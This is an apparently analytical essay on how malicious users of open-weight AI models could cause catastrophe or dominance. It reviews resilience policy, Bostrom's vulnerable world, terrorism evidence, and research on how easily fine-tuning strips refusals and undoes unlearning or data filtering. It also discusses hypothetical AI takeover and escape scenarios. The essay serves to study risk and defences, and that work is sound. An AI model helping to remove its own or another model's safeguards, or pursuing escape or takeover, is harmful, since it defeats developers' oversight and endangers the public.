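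An unrestrained system on rented computers has no factories or army. Organisations seldom trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well on minor ones, so it would have to buy, steal or trick its way to a position of influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone would be much more capable. That is a bold claim about AI in general, but the argument about a malicious user requires only that people could use newer systems against the unrestrained one, even if they would be hopeless against it unaided.

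This view leads to a policy of resilience, in which society prepares to absorb attacks and recover from them instead of relying on keeping AI away from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudulent email. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive message from a thief's, so training it to refuse won't help much. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and because they are separate from the model, they work equally well if the thief has removed its restraints. A society that depends on a few companies to keep their model weights secret would lose that protection after one leak.

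The essay's argument is limited here because it leaves out military AI and assumes there will be no fast takeoff of the kind the takeover view depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some measures they favour, including releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) qualifies the optimism of a 2025 essay by the same writers. That essay argued that AI would change the economy slowly because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. The writers now stress that an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

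Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, partly because they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They add that free tools have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited from these tools because they know their own systems best. Defenders did worse against early internet attacks, when for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to cope if a good deal of work is done, but by their own account much of it hasn't been, and they call the US government's work on resilience so far underwhelming.

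A critical reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the comparison of AI with earlier technologies but agrees that nobody should slow the defenders down. One can therefore support stronger defences without believing that AI will develop like electricity.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants to keep AI from being controlled by a few, but he thinks spreading it around is not enough. In *d/acc* (2025), he warns that a world of many independent powers is unstable if attack is easier than defence, because it constantly risks catastrophe or permanent rule by somebody who first offers protection. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, such as air filtering, secure software and tools for checking what one reads online.

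Buterin applies this view to a takeover story in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

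He gives rough numbers for some of this. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that their effects don't overlap, but they show how several modest measures could together stop an outbreak.

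Buterin names three conditions for such defences to work. The attacking AI must not already control the police and armies, it must not be able to break into everyone's defences at once, and it must not have talked people out of defending themselves. The AI in the scenario has the trust of its developer and the US government. A malicious user with a downloaded model lacks that trust and would find it much harder to undermine any of the three conditions. Buterin expects computer security to be at its worst when only the attacker has an excellent tool for finding flaws, but when a model is public, the defenders have it too.

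Buterin's point about deterrence applies less well to this case. He thinks an AI in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, but a person who starts with nothing, or who wants to die along with everyone else, has much less to lose.

### Openness pulls both ways

Bostrom accepts the OpenAI founders' central claim that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. But openness also makes the race closer, so a careful leader is more likely to lose its lead if safety measures slow or handicap it. He thinks openness probably does more harm than good to humanity's chances of survival, although he is less worried about publishing research while advanced AI is still far off.

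Bostrom also doubts that the presence of many AIs would restrain a dangerous one. He notes that the presence of many competing humans did little to protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them. Hopeful accounts compare AIs to companies competing for customers, but companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, he suggests, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to whichever strong power looked likely to win.

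Bostrom also objects that openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their AIs may share the same flaws. If a hospital protects its network with the public model that a malicious user downloaded, the user can practise against a private copy until an attack works. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear uniformity, but they blame restriction for it, because everybody depends on the same few companies if only those companies are allowed to supply models. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Both arguments seem right. Defenders need a variety of systems, and neither publishing models nor restricting them guarantees that.

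### Whether the rivals would act in time

Rivals with better systems can hold a malicious user in check only if they use those systems against that person. Much of the benefit of doing so goes to people who did nothing, so each developer has a reason to protect its own computers and leave the rest to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that people often fail to build defences even after a first disaster.

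Buterin's partial answer is to make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability would apply to many organisations that have no interest in AI policy, though it would work better on a large company than on a school with one part-time technician.

Kokotajlo objected in the same discussion that defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead during a fast takeoff, and that making an AI trustworthy could by itself delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that an AI would need years to build the physical means of a takeover, so a six-month delay would matter less.

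The discussion was about a hostile AI at the frontier, whereas a malicious user's system would be behind it, because the user has the older model. If Kokotajlo is right that a six-month lead can decide the contest, the leading developers would have the advantage, provided that their own AIs are trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden suggested in the discussion that several superintelligences with bad aims might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. In that case, they would be a greater threat than the malicious user, and there would be no friendly rivals to hold the user's system in check.

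Restraints on their own AI systems may also slow defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model trained never to look for flaws in critical software is useless to the people who have to protect that software. Such a model might refuse to help a hospital's security staff probe their own network, while the malicious user's copy complied. Developers can relax the rules for people they trust. Anthropic does something like this in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they can secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. Defenders would also have to obey the law, so a company that traced an attack to a stranger's rented servers could not simply seize them.

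Rivals would have to find the system first. Nobody can watch a private copy of a model, so they would see only its effects, such as thefts and break-ins, and would have to connect them. A system can probably hide for a long time if it stays small, but to dominate it must grow, and its increasing use of money and machines gives others more to notice. How much warning rivals get depends mainly on how fast the system grows.

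Buterin's earlier essay called for defensive technology without saying how to slow dangerous AI. In *d/acc*, he says the most compelling criticism of that essay was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years. In response, he suggests building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed their approval every week, and the approval would cover all such chips or none. This could stop a malicious user who depends on rented data centres, but it would take the same hardware away from the defenders and leave home computers running. Buterin calls it a stopgap because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

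### If attack is easier than defence

Even with all these advantages, better-equipped rivals could fail to protect people in fields where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model of proteins could easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model had designed. Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to engineer, devastating to the natural environment and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more people who could make it, the more likely one of them would release it through malice, blackmail or accident.

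This objection weakens the hope that rivals would prevent a catastrophe more than the hope that they would prevent dominance. Anyone seeking dominance has to survive retaliation, and if attacking is easy, it is easy for their rivals too. To dominate, the malicious user would have to disarm every serious rival before any could strike back, starting with an older model and far less hardware.

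## The view that catastrophe would come without dominance

Other writers think an unrestrained system could cause a catastrophe without coming to dominate the world, the outcome that the takeover view and its critics disagree about. It might help its user kill millions of people before anybody stopped them, even if it never improved itself, never gained a second computer and stayed far behind its rivals.

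### Enough skill in one field

The usual case for worrying about superintelligence is that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Sotala points out that taking over would depend on only some of a superintelligence's abilities, so an AI with just those abilities would be as dangerous as one that excelled at everything. He calls them crucial capabilities and discusses three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He expects there are others.

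Sotala argues that an AI needs to be superhuman only in the respects that matter, in reply to sceptics who sometimes say that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because intelligence isn't a single quantity. A system that is very bad at running a shop could still cause a disaster if it is good enough at attacking computer networks.

How capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the world's defences. The same skill in biological warfare is less dangerous where doctors detect outbreaks early and vaccines arrive quickly, so testing the model alone can't show how dangerous it is. Sometimes ordinary skill is enough. Sotala notes that anyone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence.

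Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, ten million deaths, is about one in 800 people alive today. He adds that such an event could lead to a worse one through what he calls global turbulence, in which institutions come under strain and people find it harder to coordinate and plan ahead. If another AI project then got out of control, it might do more damage than it would in calmer times. Sotala's claim is about the severity of a later failure, but a world that is worse at coordinating would presumably also be worse at resisting a deliberate takeover.

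Sotala was writing about an AI that acts for itself, and so had to explain why it would attack before it was strong enough to win. One reason is that it might expect another AI to move first. In a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", several escaped systems attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. A malicious user makes this explanation unnecessary, because the user decides when to attack. The user can also plan, rent a building and run errands, so the system only has to supply the expertise that the user lacks. But the attack then depends on what the user can do by hand, and good advice doesn't replace the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

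### Malicious people with better means

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a poisonous chemical on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its chapter on malicious use with this attack. The attack shows that some organised groups do want mass death, though people who think about AI sometimes treat that idea as fanciful. Such groups can also fall far short of their aim, as Aum did when its attempts at biological attacks killed no one, as far as is known, despite its money and trained scientists.

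Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will close this gap. Like Bengio, they stress that one malicious person is enough, and they add that one group is also enough to release a dangerous technology. If one research team thinks that publishing a biological AI model will do more good than harm, it can go ahead even if every other team disagrees, so the least cautious team determines whether the model is published.

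They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, which AI assistants could increase by orders of magnitude. If each such person had a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance each year of deliberately starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 3% with 30,000 people and about 95% with three million.

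The illustration assumes the newcomers would be as likely to succeed as the experts, which they probably wouldn't be. An expert has practised the laboratory work and can often tell when a chatbot is wrong, while a novice may follow bad advice for months without noticing. If each newcomer were a hundred times less likely to succeed than an expert, adding nearly three million of them would only about double the risk.

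Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the attacker has the advantage in biology because a disease spreads by itself. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Clean air and quick testing, which Buterin recommends, would slow such a disease, but they have to be in place before it appears.

Their chemical example is similar to Yampolskiy's story of the cancer cure that an intruder turns into a cause of cancer. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing safe medicines so that it favoured toxicity instead. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them already known to be deadly. Such a list saves an attacker some research, but they would still have to make the substance and spread it, and Aum's results suggest that those steps are much of the difficulty.

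### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the worry to technology as a whole. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck.

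Bostrom's best-known example concerns nuclear weapons. They need materials that are very hard to produce, which limits them to states, but nobody could have been sure of this before physicists worked out the details. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have been willing to do it, and cities could hardly have survived.

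The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. That is now about 1.2 billion people, more than a hundred times Sotala's threshold.

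An unrestrained AI system could contribute to catastrophe without being a black ball itself. Some kinds of destruction are rare mostly because they require years of training, and a knowledgeable assistant that never refuses would make them easier. How much easier is an empirical question that can't be answered with the urn metaphor. The metaphor also leaves out timing. If people invent a defence first, a technology that would otherwise have been a black ball may do little harm.

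In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers how AI could lead to catastrophe without dominance. One scenario ends in a "permanently vulnerable world", where cheap and powerful weapons have spread so widely that no government can protect its people from them. Of the eight weapons technologies in the report, Martin is most worried in the near term about biological weapons and cyberattacks, because much of the work resembles software, they could do great damage, and they are becoming easier to obtain. Orbital weapons and nanoweapons are more distant. Martin rates the scenarios by intuition rather than from data, so the ranking is more useful for deciding what to study than for estimating risk.

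Bostrom's possible remedy is also alarming, because a state might have to watch everyone all the time to stop every individual who might use a black ball. Martin warns of "mission creep", in which governments introduce surveillance that they need against people with dangerous AI, then use it for other purposes until it supports a permanent dictatorship. In that case, a malicious user would have helped bring about dominance by a government rather than by an AI.

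### Working backwards from a first attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) is about a much smaller disaster, a future cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The paper examines mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to such an attack, at every stage from building a model to releasing it. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

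Stephen Casper, one of the paper's four authors and the lead author of the earlier work on open-weight models, explained the paper to the Harvard Gazette. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that the researchers borrowed these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. Sotala's threshold for deaths is 200,000 times higher. Casper hopes the work will help prevent a first attack or, failing that, help people learn from it quickly enough to prevent a second.

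Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model, including one whose refusals somebody has removed. The prediction is cautious because it rules out little except a closed model with good safeguards. It implies that the attacker doesn't need the best model in the world or one that improves itself. It also spreads the responsibility, since a website that hosts altered models contributes to the danger even if it trained none of them, as does a government that never asks developers to test for it.

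### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Much of the evidence that AI could help terrorists shows only that a model provided dangerous information. The person asking might have found the same information in a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that what matters is marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with existing tools. ("Foundation model" is a term for a large general-purpose AI model.)

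"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six things that a proper risk assessment should cover: the specific threat, the risk that exists without open models, the defences that exist without them, evidence of the added risk, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and the assessment's assumptions. The paper applies this framework to earlier studies and finds the research insufficient to establish the added risk from open models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. This doesn't show that the added risk is zero, but it does mean that a frightening answer from a chatbot isn't enough evidence, and that those who say open models make mass murder easier need to support the claim.

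Writers on terrorism give a further reason for doubt. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy West Point, argues that many of the threats people expect from new technology remain hypothetical because terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and reports that guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. But a downloaded model is also cheap and easy to adapt, so terrorists' habits give more reason to doubt that they will attempt exotic weapons than that they will use AI.

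Terrorists already use AI. Antonia Juelich, another of the Belfer Center authors, interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against extremist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but this doesn't establish that those people would have lived if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

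Tech Against Terrorism also tests how willing AI models are to help with terrorism. In its pilot, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) later reported that three in five models had failed. The test rates answers, so it can't measure how many attacks they would make possible. The project's director argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within this limit what matters is whether the model cooperates. The director also thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which would leave capability as the only limit on the threat.

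In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had obtained plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The test strengthens the case that AI helps terrorists, but it weakens the case that altered open models add much, because all four chatbots are closed. An attacker who can get the same plan from a chatbot gains less by removing the restraints from a downloaded model, though doing so still keeps their requests private from the developer.

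The evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely has changed but remains inconclusive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, which found that AI gave no significant advantage in planning a biological attack, with a December 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, which concluded that AI models do increase the risk. The two used different methods, so their different findings may not reflect a change in the models. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI of the report by Bengio and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than a measured effect. BISI also notes that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards, so a malicious user would have nothing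 to remove from most of them.

Doubters also have recent events in computer security to consider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his views on the danger from open models after a run of critical software flaws in October 2026. He describes a rapid rise in known flaws and overstretched response teams, but sees the teams' extra work as a sign that the system is functioning. A known flaw adds harm only if an attacker uses it before someone fixes it.

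Since 2024, evidence has accumulated that AI gives some help with ordinary attacks, but nobody has shown that it helps enough for an attacker to kill millions. Nobody could run a realistic experiment to test this, and waiting for a real case would mean failing to prevent one.

### Three steps and an attack

On this view, a catastrophe doesn't require the fourth and fifth steps from removal to dominance, which are growing and outrunning everyone else. After the first three steps, the user has to carry out an attack instead. In the invented numbers used earlier, the fourth and fifth steps had a combined chance of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Once the first three steps were complete, catastrophe would therefore be more likely than dominance if an attack had more than a 0.5% chance of killing ten million people.

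The third step also changes, because the system needs enough ability in only one dangerous field, not in everything a bid for power requires. Capability restraints are therefore more promising. A developer can try to leave out knowledge of dangerous biology without ruining the product, and a user who lacks that knowledge will find it hard to put back.

Better-equipped rivals protect less against this kind of catastrophe than against dominance, because a system that only advises its user can stay small and hidden until the attack. The number of malicious users also matters more, since several could each cause a catastrophe.

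However, each successful attack would do less harm than a takeover. A takeover that killed everyone would cause about 800 times as many deaths as an attack that killed ten million people, so the attack would have to be about 800 times as likely to cause the same expected deaths. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for catastrophe without dominance and still worry more about takeover. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* takes roughly this position. It regards precautions against chemical and biological misuse of open models as easily worthwhile, but its greatest concern is much more powerful systems that could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity.

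## Whether restraints can survive a hostile owner

All three views assume that a malicious user can remove a system's restraints. If developers could build restraints that users couldn't remove, a downloaded model would be much less dangerous, even if AI systems can grow very fast and the world's defences are weak.

### Unlimited attempts in private

A company that runs a closed model can respond to an attack by changing its filters overnight or retraining the model. A developer that releases the weights has to choose every defence before release. Someone who holds the weights is already free of the external restraints, and can alter the model, test it and start again from a fresh copy if the attempt fails, as often as their budget allows and without anyone noticing.

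Behavioural restraints are fragile because developers add them after a language model has gained most of its knowledge. That knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The later training that teaches it to refuse is much shorter and leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a minimal "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden abilities back.

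### Twenty-one altered models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit AI security group FAR.AI, measured how well refusals survive tampering. The researchers subjected each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method and kept the most damaging result.

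An automated grader scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the researchers could make some models score as very harmful while damaging them so badly that they weren't much help. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the general test when the researchers dropped the limit.

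Even with the condition, each of the 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also raised the scores, so people can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In a few preliminary tests on larger models, one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

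The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Five were research versions of a single Llama model with added defences, and others were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, which had fewer refusals to lose. The scores also rate how answers read and don't show whether anyone could carry out the instructions. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, because the restraints also failed in the models with the most safety training.

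The best defence in the study was TAR. A published version of Llama with this defence had a worst harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but its score on the general test was only about 18%, down from 45%. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general scores to below 10%, and tampering still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

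The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and very little harmful data. One defence tuned against that attack cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore stop accidents and half-hearted attempts, but even the tuned ones failed against a full-strength attack.

### Resisting, forgetting and never learning

TAR belongs to a family of methods that train a model to resist later tampering. The developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would make less progress. Each of these methods prepares the model for a narrow class of attacks, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a hostile owner can choose an attack outside that class.

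Another approach is unlearning, in which the developer tries to remove knowledge after the model has acquired it. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that dangerous subjects produce in the model, while preserving the activity that ordinary subjects produce. The difficulty is in telling whether the knowledge has gone or has only become hard to reach. If it is still there, a small amount of fine-tuning may restore it. People who propose new defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. When other teams attack the same defences, according to Casper and colleagues, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a handful of examples.)

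The third approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Hossain and colleagues did not test this defence, so their result doesn't show that it fails. The approach is awkward for developers because they have to decide what to leave out before the most expensive part of training and may discover a mistake only at the end.

### Deep Ignorance

Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model trained on the unfiltered data. The others had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers had filtered documents about biology relevant to weapons out of their training data.

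The full filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of the subject. Around 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small AI model trained to classify documents decided which of the rest to discard. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. For most of the training, however, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the total. Only one version used the classifier, in a shorter final phase.

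*Deep Ignorance* tested the filtered models with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question had four options, and always picking the longest gave the right answer 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model considers each answer separately. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their results on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, though EleutherAI's blog post of the same name mentions slight losses in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

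The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the subject, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered one. The unlearning methods in the comparison withstood less than a tenth as much training. Circuit breaking failed even when the further training used encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology.

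Filtering was much less effective when somebody supplied the missing information along with the question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information.

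A malicious user could therefore connect an ignorant model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model would add less danger, because anyone who can find the right passage could read it without AI. This argument holds for a fact in a single paper but is weaker for a plan that combines hundreds of papers, because the user might need the model to find and connect them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subjects better than non-experts do, which suggests that an ignorant model would search worse than a knowledgeable one, but they know of no test of this on large models.

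Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and produced models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as facts about a pathogen, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, even an excellent filter would do little to stop an AI from trying to gain power.

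### Computing is cheap, but data may not be

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Somebody who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), from the reported computing time, that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the user already had suitable data.

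That last condition could be expensive to meet. O'Brien and colleagues report that the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to collect good data. Data on dangerous work would be harder to get than their relatively harmless substitute. But data is as easy to copy as weights, so only one person would have to collect it.

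Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied a case where the data is mostly public. They trained models on proteins instead of language, the largest with 3 billion weights, and left out proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning the models on the omitted proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The study measured only how well the models predict proteins, and making a dangerous virus requires much more than that.

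Some of the same study's results are encouraging for developers. The cost of restoring the ability rose with model size, at least tripling between 650 million and 3 billion weights. Models also had to be trained on data about a family of viruses to become good at predicting it, and data on other families was not enough. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data may protect people better than filtering alone.

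### Ignorant models that learn quickly

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, whether missing knowledge had caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its learning speed. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error, by an amount that depends partly on the other weights. So models with different weights can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds.

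One example in the paper is a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*. The model multiplies its input *x*, which is always 1 or −1, by both weights, so its output is *abx*. The task is to return *x* unchanged, which requires *ab* = 1. The error is ½(*ab* − 1)², and one training step of size 1 adds (1 − *ab*)*b* to *a* and (1 − *ab*)*a* to *b*.

Suppose one copy starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and another with both weights at 0. Both copies output 0 whatever the input, so neither has any information about the task, and someone who checked only for that information would rate them equally safe. But in the first copy, the step adds 1 to *a* and nothing to *b*, so *ab* = 1 and the copy performs the task perfectly after a single step. The step adds nothing to either weight in the second copy, so this kind of training will never teach it anything.

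Rosati and colleagues then took the unfiltered and the most strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and changed some of their weights without changing any of their answers, which took very little computation. They fine-tuned each version on about 1,170 of the biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 held-out questions. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

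| Model | Score on the training questions | Score on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Although the unfiltered model had trained on all the dangerous material, rewriting made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Once rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were arranged.

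Their results don't fully support that. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap could be due to chance, but so could its disappearance in a larger test. They also didn't try rewriting the unfiltered model to learn faster. A hostile owner would use the fastest-learning version of any model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning filtered and unfiltered models. Training for 293 steps on exam questions is also a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific documents. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering can still be useful.

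The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiment. Showing that a model lacks some knowledge now doesn't prove that it will be slow to relearn it. A developer also can't rely on an arrangement of weights that happens to learn slowly, because the owner may be able to rearrange them, so a claim that the model resists relearning has to hold for the fastest-learning arrangement the owner can reach.

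O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In the earlier blog post, EleutherAI claimed only that filtering makes tampering harder, and said that filtering wouldn't withstand unlimited good data. It also invited others to look for cases where the models were less resistant to tampering than the original tests suggested.

### The cost of removal

Counting steps makes it hard to compare defences, because steps vary in size and a determined user can run as many as they like. A more useful measure is the cost of removing a restraint as a share of the cost of training an equally capable model without it. At 100%, a malicious user would do as well to train a model from scratch, so the restraint would remove the whole advantage of starting from somebody else's model, at least for the ability in question. Raising the share further would add no useful protection.

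So far, researchers have reached a tiny fraction of that. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by training models to avoid a subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, restoring the lost medical ability took 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. General abilities declined little, though ability in biology, the closest subject, declined more.

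The twentyfold improvement raised the amount of fine-tuning from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to pretrain the model. The next table compares this with the other experiments, using token counts as a rough measure of compute.

| Experiment | Further training needed to restore the ability | Share of the original training |
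|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 0.1 million tokens | about 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 2.1 million tokens | about 0.01% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | more than 305 million tokens | more than 0.05% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | up to 1.4 billion tokens | up to about 0.4% |

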